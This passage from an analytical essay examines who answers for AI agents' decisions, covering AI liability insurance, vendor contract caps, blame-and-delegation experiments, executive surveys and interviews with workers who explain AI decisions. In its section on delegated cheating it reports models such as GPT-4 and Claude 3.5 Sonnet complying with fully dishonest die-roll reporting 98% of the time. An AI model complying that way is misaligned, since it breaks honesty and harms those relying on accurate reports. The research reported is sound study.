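The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, offers up to $50 million in cover per customer, tied to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. At its launch, AIUC said that companies hesitated to deploy AI partly because they didn't know who would be held accountable if something went wrong (Insurance Journal, 2025). This supports the idea that accountability is a barrier, though AIUC has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells a remedy.

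Since 2018, Munich Re has sold policies that pay if an AI system is less accurate than its developer guaranteed. If the guarantee allows an AI agent that handles refunds to misjudge 1% of cases and the agent misjudges 3%, the parties only have to agree on how to count the mistakes, not on what caused them or who was at fault.

Cowbell's policy for smaller American businesses, available from 1 January 2027, covers AI agents that exceed their authority. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the events that trigger it include an agent acting "without required approval" and making discriminatory decisions with no human involved. The policy can also pay to investigate the incident and preserve evidence. In Utah, malpractice insurance covers an AI system that renews prescriptions, even though a human normally needs a licence to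 make such medical decisions.

It's hard to tell how much protection all this provides. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 threats from AI with 26 policies, endorsements and exclusions. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 53% of the cases where the public material took any position on it. The researchers call this figure an upper bound because they relied mostly on what insurers advertise, and the actual contracts may be narrower.

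Most companies also haven't bought a specialist policy, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Rosanes reports that building contractors have no state-approved standalone product to replace the cover that the exclusions remove. Demand seems strong, at least in surveys. CSIS cites a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, in which more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative-AI cover.

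### What vendors will pay for

OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event. CSIS reports that Anthropic and other developers of large models offer comparable terms. A company that wants a single vendor to hold accountable for AI errors may therefore be able to recover no more than a year's fees.

The main exception is intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google indemnify business customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's rights. These indemnities don't cover bodily injury, defamation, employment discrimination or harm from an agent's independent actions, which remain subject to the cap.

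This division makes some sense. Whether a model reproduces protected text depends heavily on how the vendor trained it, which the customer can't check, while the damage from a wrong answer, such as a house fire, depends more on how the customer uses the model. But it also means that vendors mostly indemnify customers for what a model writes and not for losses caused by its decisions. A company that gives its agent more authority therefore takes on more of the risk that the vendor has declined.

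Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. But CSIS says even they often accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few companies sell the most capable models. Small customers generally have to take the standard contract.

Vendors also have trouble insuring themselves. OpenAI reportedly had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in 2025, while Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. A vendor that promised to pay for every customer's losses would struggle to find an insurer for that liability.

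### Correlated losses

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. The insurer pays out $1 million a year on average, and if the losses are independent, its payouts will exceed $2 million less than once in 500 years. If all the shops use the same AI model, and a fault in it hits every shop at once, the average is still $1 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. It would have to keep far more money in reserve and charge higher premiums to cover the expense.

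The second case is an extreme, since shops give their agents different instructions and limits, but it worries insurers most. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Leung and colleagues found no product on the market that covers losses accumulating across many customers in this way. Low coverage limits on each policy are one way for an insurer to keep its total payout manageable.

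Human errors can be correlated too, for example when a whole industry follows the same bad advice, but people usually differ enough in training, attention and judgement for some of them to notice the mistake. Putting a human back in charge would therefore help only if that person decided independently of the model. If many supervisors approved the same model's recommendations without reading them, they would all make the same mistake at the same time.

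Insurers' other main complaint is that they often don't know which AI models a company uses or whether the controls it describes exist. They also have little history to go on, and the known losses range from about 800 Canadian dollars in the Air Canada case to Anthropic's $1.5 billion. These problems make it hard to set a price, but they don't arise because nobody can punish an AI system. Better data could reduce most of them without making AI systems any more accountable.

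*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by AIUC and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, argues that policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates on incident data, standards and monitoring. This is a hopeful forecast from people with an interest in it. The report also says that agents' capabilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability, which makes them harder to insure.

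### Whether insurance removes the barrier

CSIS argues in a paper that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. Fathom funded the paper, which recommends the licensed AI auditors that Fathom promotes. CSIS compares these businesses to oil tankers, which can't enter most large ports without liability insurance. The comparison fits some businesses well. Gallagher, for example, warns builders that an AI exclusion in their insurance could affect whether they qualify to bid for a project. But a shop doesn't have to show proof of insurance before it automates refunds, and a large company can pay for small mistakes out of its profits.

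Where insurance is available, a company can treat accountability for AI errors as a cost. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, treat automation as acceptable when its benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. In the earlier worked example, the firm would return to a human decision-maker only if using AI added more than $240,000 a year to its premium, but a discount of just over $15,000 would be enough for the firm to pay for a reviewer.

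An insurer that offered such a discount would provide some accountability. It could ask how the agent is supervised, demand an explanation after a claim, and raise the premium if the answer was poor, which is close to what Bovens means by a forum. Beazley already makes its cover conditional on answers to questions about how a company governs its AI. But the record of cyber insurance is discouraging. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study, cited by CSIS, that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make their customers more secure.

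Even generous insurance leaves some consequences uncovered. Cowbell's policy may pay certain fines and punitive damages, but only where the law permits. An insurer can pay for a defence lawyer but can't take on a client's prison sentence, restore a doctor's licence, or win back customers' trust. These risks give companies a lasting reason to want a careful person involved, though not necessarily to have that person make each decision, as the rules on certifying company accounts show.

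Exclusions like Berkley's could matter most for senior executives. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, warns that directors and officers may wrongly believe their usual policies cover claims involving AI. A company can treat an uninsured loss as a cost of doing business, but an executive who might have to pay personally has a much stronger reason to check the AI system's decisions, or to refuse to let it make them.

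## Experiments on blame and delegation

A manager who expects blame for an AI system's mistakes has a reason to keep control of its decisions. But if delegating a decision reduces the blame, the same fear is a reason to delegate. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly by paying volunteers to play simple games. People in these games delegated to other people to escape punishment. The evidence that delegating to a machine gives similar protection is weaker. In an experiment with more than 800 managers, though, participants were much less willing to give authority to an AI system than to a person who had produced identical work.

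### Letting someone else be unfair

In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), students in Zurich played a game in groups of four. The first player could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for the first and second players and 1 each for the other two, or could leave that choice to the second player. One of the other two players could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the rest of the group. Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs, about $2.40 at the time.

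First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they instead delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, first players lost only 1.31 points and second players lost 3.96. Many first players seem to have expected this, since 56% delegated when punishment was possible and only 17% when it was not. Each percentage comes from only about 35 first players, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance. Delegating also earned first players more on average than making either choice themselves. When other students played the game ten times, with new partners each time, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

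This result is good evidence for blame avoidance. The second player had no extra skill or information, so the usual business reasons for delegating can't explain it.

Bartling and Fischbacher also propose measuring each player's responsibility for an unfair outcome in proportion to how much their move raised its probability. In the version with punishment, the chance of an unfair split was about 39% before anyone moved. Delegating raised it to 40%, because 40% of second players chose unfairly. An unfair choice by the second player then raised it to 100%. The first player therefore accounted for 1 percentage point of the increase and the second player for 60. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions.

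The measure suggests that delegating shifts less blame when the delegate is predictable. If second players had chosen unfairly 95% of the time and first players had behaved as before, the chance of an unfair split would have been about 69% before anyone moved, and delegating would have raised it to 95%. A first player who delegated would have caused 26 of the 31 points between 69% and certainty. A shop director who hands refunds to an AI agent known to refuse nearly everyone should get most of the blame, at least from customers who know how the agent behaves.

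In another version, the first player could delegate the choice to a die that gave the unfair split 40% of the time. Like an AI agent, a die can't be punished. First players lost 2.98 points when the die landed on the unfair split, compared with 4.64 when they chose it themselves. Delegating to the die reduced their punishment by about a third, while delegating to a person reduced it by about two-thirds. Most of the punishment they avoided by using the die disappeared instead of falling on somebody else. The first and second players together lost about 3.7 points after an unfair roll, compared with about 5 when the first player chose unfairly.

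### Letting a machine fail

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether delegating to an algorithm shields people from blame in the way that delegating to a person can. At a German university, 149 participants each solved ten picture puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's pay. For about half of them the delegate was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to be as accurate as the people in the room. The person affected could add up to €4 to the decision-maker's pay or take up to €4 away.

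On average, people gave decision-makers a small reward even when the answer was wrong. In the group with human delegates, decision-makers got 73 cents for their own wrong answer and 83 cents for the delegate's, which wasn't a significant difference. In the group with the algorithm, they got 85 cents for their own wrong answer and €1.30 for the algorithm's, which was significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to escape punishment by delegating to a machine than to a person.

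That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. People gained 44 cents by delegating to the algorithm and 10 cents by delegating to a person, but the paper reports no direct test of whether those gains differ. A rough calculation from its averages and p-values suggests that if the type of delegate made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in five.

Participants didn't try to exploit the algorithm either. About 56% of those who could delegate to the algorithm did so, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to another person, and the difference was again not significant. People who doubted their own answers delegated more often, whether to the algorithm or to a person.

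Other experiments have found little sign that people punish others differently for using AI. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), people considered selfish decision-makers more responsible when they had followed advice from an AI system rather than a person, but punished them no differently. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were about as generous when the other person had chosen to hand a decision to a language model as when the model had been assigned at random.

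People sometimes punish the machine itself, but Eng and Yam report in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* that people then feel less satisfied that justice has been done than after punishing a human. This supports the earlier point that retiring a faulty agent may not satisfy people who want someone to blame.

### Blame for overruling the machine

The threat of punishment can also push a professional to follow an AI system. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in the journal NEJM AI, asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had also missed it.

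A radiologist who expects jurors to blame doctors for ignoring an AI system's correct warnings has a reason to act on its warnings even when they look wrong. The radiologist still signs the report and the patient can still sue, but some of the real authority moves to the AI system. In this case, delegation increases because a human is accountable. The effect could be weaker for false alarms, since jurors might also blame a doctor for following a mistaken warning that led to needless surgery.

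### Asking a machine to cheat

People also behave well because they dislike thinking of themselves as dishonest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether using a machine weakens that restraint. In their first experiment, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

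| How the person reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll personally | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated more when they could give less explicit instructions. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to write "report a six when the die shows a two". Similarly, a shop director might hesitate to tell a clerk to refuse valid claims, but could easily tell an AI agent to keep refund costs low.

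How vague an instruction is may matter more than whether it goes to a person or a machine, because managers can give people vague instructions too. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no significant difference between instructions for people and for machines.

When instructed to be completely dishonest, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. Human agents given the same instructions were much more likely to refuse, even though Köbis and colleagues paid them to comply. Explicitly forbidding the models to misreport rolls reduced their cheating more than a general reminder about honesty did. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

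This comparison shows that a company that replaces a clerk could lose someone willing to refuse a bad order, which is different from losing accountability. The human agents who refused to cheat gave up money by doing so, seemingly out of conscience. An employee like that can be valuable to a company even if nobody would ever punish them for obeying.

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. The researchers expected more of them to choose the machine when its instructions could be vague, but about half delegated regardless of the type of instruction. As with Feier and colleagues' algorithm, people didn't seek out the machine for the protection from blame it offered. But neither experiment is a strong test of blame avoidance, because one involved no punishment by other players and the other involved honest mistakes that people mostly forgave. A better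 test would replace the second player in Bartling and Fischbacher's game with an AI agent.

### Calling an AI agent an employee

Some companies now give AI agents names and job titles. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether this affects how carefully managers check an agent's work. The team, from Boston University and Boston Consulting Group, surveyed 1,261 managers and executives in human resources and finance. About a week later, 857 of them returned for an experiment, and the main analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

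Each manager had 20 minutes to find errors in five documents (job descriptions for HR managers, budgets for finance managers). The researchers randomly assigned the managers to three groups, which read different accounts of who had drafted the documents. The first group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. The second read that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to them and appeared on their department's organization chart. The third read that the author was Alex, a human employee who reported to them. The documents and errors were the same in every group.

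Across all the managers, calling the AI system an employee made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Effects appeared among the roughly 23% of managers whose own companies already listed AI agents on their organization charts.

| | All managers: AI tool | Change with "AI employee" | Companies with AI on the chart: AI tool | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 41% | Almost none | 37% | −7 points |
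| Asked for a second review when it could cost them | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

Wiles and colleagues report a 16% drop in performance, measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of the manager's flags that were correct.

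Public accounts of the experiment have often left out the split among managers. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that "managers identified 18% fewer errors", as if this applied to managers in general. Rogelberg's *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Fortune, 2026) makes the same omission. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* more accurately notes that the label barely mattered for most managers. The full results make it unlikely that the label reduced the average share of errors found by more than about 4 percentage points.

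In BCG's summary, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also write that the experiment found humanizing AI can erode professional identity and trust. But in the March 2026 draft of the paper, those links are correlations from the earlier survey. The experiment found no significant effect on managers' worries about their jobs.

The result for companies with AI on the org chart is plausible but needs replication. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at such companies, each of the three groups had only about 60 of them. The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the main outcomes but doesn't mention splitting the results this way, and the full analysis plan isn't public. The managers at these companies also tended to be more junior and to work for larger firms. The researchers checked that company size, industry and daily AI use didn't produce the same pattern,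 but they reported no such check for seniority.

The descriptions differed in more than the word "employee". The first group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it. The second read that ALEX-3 had drafted the documents and had been on the team for six months. Managers in the second group might have felt less accountable simply because they hadn't drafted the documents.

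Matthew Kropp of BCG told Rogelberg that asking for another review amounted to "passing the buck", but the experiment's incentives make that less clear. Managers gained three bonus tickets for requesting a second review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Most caught fewer than half, so asking was usually the right choice. At companies with AI on the chart, managers reviewing ALEX-3's work checked it less well than those reviewing the tool's work, but they made the right choice on whether to request a second review about 17 percentage points more often.

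Whether anyone could punish the author made no measurable difference to how well managers checked the work. Across the full sample, they found almost exactly the same share of errors in drafts by Alex, the human employee, as in the tool's drafts. Managers can discipline Alex for careless work, so those who relied on that threat might have checked Alex's drafts less closely. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, reports instead that managers were most careful with the human's work, but the full-sample result does not support this.

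Wiles advises companies to give every agent a human owner who is responsible for what it does, which resembles Willison's rule about directly responsible individuals. That may well help, but the experiment didn't test it. An owner would also need enough time to do the job. Even managers in the AI tool group, who accepted most of the accountability, missed more than half of the errors in the 20 minutes they had.

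In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) suggest treating blame directed at an AI system as a clue to what went wrong. For example, if employees complain that they couldn't change the system's decisions, the company may have taken away too much of their control. A manager who blames the AI may be making an excuse, but on this view the company should still find out whether the manager had a real chance to catch the mistake.

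### Whether managers would hand over the decision

Wiles and colleagues also asked the managers how much authority their company should give an assistant like the one whose work they had reviewed. About 43% of the AI tool group would let it make at least some decisions without human intervention, compared with about 66% for the human employee. Calling the AI system an employee raised the share to about 48%, which wasn't a significant increase.

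This gap of 23 percentage points is what the barrier theory predicts. The drafts were equally flawed, yet managers trusted the human with more authority. In the AI tool group, 88% preferred investing in the AI system to spending the same amount on new staff, so the managers weren't hostile to AI. But they may have had reasons other than accountability, such as expecting Alex to learn from mistakes or handle unusual cases better. More than two-fifths would still give the AI tool some authority, so whatever held the others back was not a complete barrier.

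Colaiacovo and Koning (2026) measured beliefs about an AI system's performance separately from willingness to delegate to it. For a Harvard Business School working paper, summarised in *AI delegation is a management choice, not a capability test*, they surveyed 199 founders of North American technology start-ups. The founders estimated how often AI could answer customer-service questions as well as a skilled human, and how likely they would be to delegate the work. On average, they put the chance of delegating at 74% for a human working with AI, 42% for a human alone and 39% for AI alone.

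Founders with similar beliefs about AI's performance still differed widely in their willingness to let it work alone, so something besides expected accuracy was affecting them. Possible reasons include accountability, fear of damaging the brand, and fear of losing sight of what customers want. The experiment didn't separate these reasons.

The researchers also randomly gave founders optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance. The optimistic version raised their estimates of performance by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4. If the information worked only by changing those estimates, each additional point of estimated performance raised willingness to delegate by about 0.8 points. That is hard to reconcile with a strict rule against giving authority to anything that can't be held accountable. However, the founders were only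 stating their intentions about customer service, and most of them sold AI products.

### From a game to a company

The sums at stake in the games were tiny. Participants in Köbis and colleagues' die-rolling task could earn at most 60 cents from their reports, while a manager who wrongly delegates a large decision could lose their career. Higher stakes might make managers more eager to use an AI system to avoid blame, but they might also make them check its work more carefully.

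The players in Zurich also knew who had made each choice. A customer who can't get a refund may not know whether a clerk or an AI agent refused it, let alone who set the agent's limits. Blame may therefore be easier to escape in a large company than in the laboratory. But a company can decide in advance that a particular executive will answer for the agent, and a court can make the company pay no matter whom its customers blame.

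None of these experiments tests the competition theory, because no participant had a rival who could undercut them by automating. Even if managers prefer to keep a human involved, as the experiments suggest, they might delegate to AI under pressure to match a competitor's savings.

A company with many AI agents could run a more realistic experiment. It could pick half of the agents at random, give each a named owner whose bonus depends on the agent's mistakes, and compare how many decisions staff let each group make over a year. The barrier theory predicts that the agents with owners would get more authority, while blame avoidance predicts less.

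## What executives and workers say about delegating to AI

In spring 2025, 10% of respondents to a large international survey of executives agreed that AI systems had decision-making authority, and 35% expected this within three years. By the time of the survey, some American bank employees were already explaining to customers why software had refused them a loan. Executives and workers can describe real organisations, unlike players in laboratory games, but their accounts don't show how much of companies' caution is about accountability rather than mistakes, security or cost.

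### The executive survey

The percentages come from an annual survey by MIT Sloan Management Review, a business magazine, and BCG, a consultancy that also sponsors the survey. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) is based on survey answers from 2,102 people in 116 countries and interviews with 11 executives. The table gives the share of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed with each statement.

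| Statement | Now | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| "AI systems work with ambiguous inputs" | 37% | 57% |
| "AI systems work independently from humans" | 14% | 39% |
| "AI systems have decision-making authority" | 10% | 35% |

The last statement doesn't define "authority". Suppose the kettle shop's agent settles every refund under $100, but a supervisor can overturn any of its decisions. One director might agree that the agent has decision-making authority because it decides the refunds, while another might disagree because the supervisor can overrule it. If most executives answered like the second director, the 10% figure measures formal authority and leaves out much of the real authority that AI systems had.

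Some of the other answers suggest that companies already give AI agents some authority. Among respondents whose organisations already used AI agents extensively, 52% said that their agents could interact with each other in internal processes without human involvement. If a sales agent and a warehouse agent settle a stock order between themselves, they have real authority over that order. In the same group, 54% reported investing in AI that "decides and implements", compared with 79% for AI that gives insights to a human decision-maker. These figures cover only the heaviest users, and the investments may not have produced working systems yet.

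BCG announced the change from 10% to 35% as a 250% increase, which is correct but looks large because the starting figure is small. About two-thirds of respondents did not agree that AI systems would have decision-making authority even in 2028.

Expectations are also a poor guide to what companies will do. In the same series of surveys, the share of organisations using AI fell from 57% in 2020 to 50% in 2023, then jumped to 70% in 2024, so a forecast that extended the trend in 2023 would have been badly wrong. The executives who answered in spring 2025 were also judging much weaker agents than those on sale now.

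A second figure from the two partners is harder to trace. *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission?* (Kleppe, Mills and colleagues, 2025) reports 69% agreement with a statement that companies need "new management approaches" to hold AI agents accountable. It attributes the figure to the executive survey, but the figure doesn't appear in the survey's report, and the link provided leads to an article about the partners' panel of AI experts. The 69% therefore probably describes a small group of experts, not 2,102 executives. The statement also assumes that a company can hold an AI agent accountable, contrary to the IBM slide.

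In the survey, 28% of respondents whose organisations had no plans for AI agents thought that using AI increases human accountability for decisions, compared with 39% of those whose organisations used agents extensively. Of the second group, 45% also expected fewer layers of middle management. A company that experienced both changes would have fewer managers answering for more decisions, with less time for each one.

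The executives whom Ransbotham and colleagues interviewed talked more about mistakes than about blame. Margery Connor, Chevron's chief data and analytics officer, said that a human always reviews AI output to determine "whether it makes sense or not". Another leader described keeping humans out of the loop for some low-risk uses. Connor's reason for human review would weaken as AI systems became more reliable.

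### What holds companies back

If accountability is the barrier, we would expect companies to hold back even where they trust an AI system to be accurate, secure and cheap. *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable* (Hron, 2026) describes a lawyer who is still accountable for work an AI system does on her behalf, and calls this mismatch "one of the biggest barriers to enterprise AI deployment". Joel Hron is chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, which sells software to lawyers, so his opinion is informed, but he has a commercial interest in the subject.

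The lawyer's situation differs somewhat from the one on the slide because somebody is accountable for her AI system's work. She has reason to be cautious, since she may have to answer for work she can't supervise. If clients and regulators stopped holding her responsible, she might delegate more. Her firm could also make her less cautious by giving her better ways to check the work or by persuading the vendor to share the liability, though neither would make the AI system itself accountable.

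AllMind's *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap* summarises a panel at a Fortune event, where other business leaders named security and governance as the main obstacle to letting agents act instead of only retrieving information. Dev Rishi of Rubrik, a data-security company, estimated that about half of firms were experimenting with agents, 13% were scaling up their use, and none had reached full autonomy. Governance can include deciding who answers for an agent, but security is a separate problem, because naming an accountable executive would not recover customers' card details if an outsider tricked a shop's agent into sending them out.

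According to PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight*, chief financial officers are growing more comfortable with AI in more roles but hesitate to give up control of executive decisions. The article describes the technology as more of a "visibility tool than an independent thinker". This suggests another reason for hesitating, which is doubt about what AI can do. A more capable system might remove that doubt.

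A 2026 Deloitte report suggests that many companies plan to use AI agents despite weak governance. Nearly 74% planned to deploy agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature model for governing them, according to Developments Today's *AI agents are becoming a governance problem, not just a productivity tool*. If both figures cover the same companies, more than half planned to deploy agents but did not yet have mature governance. They may have intended to develop it first, and an agent that only drafts letters needs little governance.

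Developments Today got the Deloitte figures from sponsored content that Deloitte's Microsoft practice helped produce. KPMG's *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise, Who Is Accountable* (2026) recommends that companies build human validation, decision rights and accountability into daily work. KPMG, Deloitte and BCG all sell advice on such matters, so they have a reason to describe accountability as a serious problem that clients can solve with help. This incentive can affect which questions they ask and which answers they put in headlines, though it doesn't make their numbers wrong.

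None of these sources ranks accountability against reliability, security and cost. A simple ranking would be hard to interpret because the categories overlap. An executive who fears a lawsuit over wrongly refused refunds could list this worry under reliability, legal risk or accountability. It would be more informative to ask executives whether they would delegate if the agent made half as many mistakes, and then whether they would if the vendor paid for every mistake. Colaiacovo and Koning came closer to this with start-up founders, whose willingness to delegate varied widely even among those who expected similar performance from AI.

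### The expert panel

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked the AI experts on their panel whether they agreed with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 who responded agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral. These are the views of a small, selected group, and the reasons they gave are more useful than the percentages.

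The statement can mean that a company shouldn't pretend its agents answer for themselves, or that it shouldn't let them decide alone. Most of the reasons SmarterArticles quotes support the first reading. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that saying agents "decide" helps firms and governments "launder responsibility". Bruno Bioni, who directs Data Privacy Brasil, objected that treating agents as autonomous gives them a legal and moral status they haven't earned. Amit Shah, chief executive of Instalily.ai, called the phrase "autonomous decision maker" a "governance fiction".

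A shop could let an agent refuse refunds on its own without conflicting with any of the three objections, as long as the shop accepts responsibility for the refusals. The vote is therefore better evidence that experts object to blaming the machine than that they object to delegation.

Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, said companies shouldn't treat agents as autonomous decision makers when the stakes are high, "but for other contexts, it may be just fine". Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the claim that governance fails when it treats agents this way, arguing that it "does not necessarily fail". Marwala seems to object partly because the claim allows no exceptions, so a single company that treated its agents as decision makers and governed them well would refute it.

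Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and three co-authors, two of them from BCG, presented the results in an article that recommends that companies "name a human accountable for every decision". The article also tells companies to "govern the system, not the agent", so that responsibility extends to the developers, the deployer and the people who decided what the agent should do. SmarterArticles sees a tension between these recommendations, because a company can name one person much more easily than it can arrange shared responsibility, and courts, regulators and journalists will look for the name first.

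The recommendations can work together if the named person answers to outsiders while everyone else still answers for their own part. The shop's head of customer service could explain a wrong refusal to the customer. The shop could then demand an explanation from the engineer who connected the agent and seek compensation from the vendor if the contract allowed it. The recommendations conflict if the shop holds only the named person accountable.

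Requiring a named person to answer for "every decision" is also demanding, unless one manager can answer for all 300 of the day's refusals. That person also has to be involved early enough to prevent a mistake, because someone who hears about it the next morning can only apologise and correct it. Stuff (2026) gives the example of an AI system that mistakenly declines a customer's bank card. Customers often learn of such a decision only when the card fails, and if the bank hasn't settled how its staff and software should work together, nobody may know who should step in or when.

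### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Ransbotham and colleagues quote Chandra Kapireddy, former head of AI at Truist Bank, as doubting that the financial industry had any customer-facing use of AI that affected decisions "without a human in the loop". But five American bank employees say in *From Tool to Agent* that a human can be in the loop without deciding anything.

Christine Lee, Min Kyung Lee and Bilge Mutlu interviewed 16 workers for that study: six doctors, five bank employees, and five people whose work an AI system scheduled or guided. All had used their system regularly for at least three months. Each worker spoke with the researchers for about 90 minutes at their workplace and demonstrated the software there. The researchers compared who made each decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences if it went wrong. They found that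 AI played three roles.

| Role of the AI system | Who decides | What the worker has to do | What workers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, in healthcare | The doctor | Check the system's suggestion and answer for the decision | Warnings about when the system might be unreliable |
| Arbiter, in lending | The AI system | Explain the decision to the customer | Reasons the customer could use, and a way to record exceptions |
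| Manager, in scheduling, hiring and similar work | The AI system, by default | Follow its output or justify departing from it | The criteria it used, and a way to challenge recurring patterns |

The doctors had both authority and accountability. "We make the final call," said one radiologist, who wanted the software to warn when a scan didn't match its training data. Experienced doctors wanted brief signals they could check quickly, while trainees needed fuller explanations to learn from. Willison recommends something similar for code.

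The bank employees answered to customers for decisions they hadn't made. One said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and said he or she could only apologize. Two branch managers recalled customers who had gone bankrupt after medical-insurance problems or natural disasters, circumstances the system gave them few ways to record.

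The researchers call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", because workers remain accountable for outcomes that the AI system decides. They use "accountability" more loosely than Bovens does. A customer can question a banker and judge the answer, but the paper describes no case in which a bank punished an employee for the system's decision. These workers mainly had to explain decisions without the information to do it well. That is unpleasant, but milder than being blamed for a fatal crash, as Elish's pilots were.

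The bankers' accounts are evidence against the forecast that companies won't let AI systems make decisions. The bankers said their banks let software approve or refuse loans, even though it couldn't be fired, and kept employees to talk to customers. But the study's definition of AI includes rule-based programs, so these systems may have little in common with today's agents. The study also included no interviews with the banks' senior managers, who might have described a way to appeal the software's decisions that employees couldn't use.

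In the third role, some workers kept the formal right to decide but found it hard to use. A recruiting director said the team usually followed the AI system's recommendation, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Because people on that team have to explain themselves only when they overrule the system, it has real authority. Mock jurors gave AI similar authority when they sided with patients whose radiologists had missed something the AI had flagged. A company that wants its staff to overrule bad recommendations could ask them for reasons whether they follow the system or overrule it.

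Workers didn't always follow the system. A crew member at a multinational chain said that when someone came to check whether staff were following the scheduling system, they complied for a while and then went back to doing what they wanted. The same worker wondered why one colleague was always assigned to the bar, which couldn't be learned from an explanation of a single day's schedule. A supply-chain analyst, however, complained that ignoring the system "breaks everything for everyone else".

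The study's sample is small, and each role belongs mostly to one sector, so the bankers' frustrations may come from the way lending works rather than from the AI system's role as arbiter. The interviews are also older than the paper's 2026 date suggests, because the researchers published the second half of the same sessions in 2024.

A multi-year field study found a similar pattern in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which makes it less likely that the problem is limited to lending. Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić described the study in Harvard Business Review in July 2026. According to SmarterArticles, they found that companies expect workers to "communicate, justify, and defend the AI-generated decisions they did not make". They also found that having to explain decisions often turned into pressure to agree with the AI system if employees had no way to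 go on learning from those who heard their explanations.

This is a problem for any company that relies on front-line staff to catch the software's mistakes. A loan officer who learns that a flood caused a customer's bankruptcy has information the software may lack. If the bank gives the officer no way to act on it, the officer can only defend the refusal and has little reason to ask the next customer what happened.

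## How much authority AI systems are given in practice

In autumn 2026, 80% of the British financial firms that answered a detailed survey had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement. Software engineers give agents much more freedom. Many let an agent edit files and run commands without approval for each step, though a person usually still decides what to build and is responsible for the result. Concerns about accountability could explain these practices, but doubts about reliability explain most of them at least as well.

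### British financial firms

The survey is the fourth that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have run together. They published the results on 26 October as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 of the 196 firms that responded completed the full version, which included the questions about agents.

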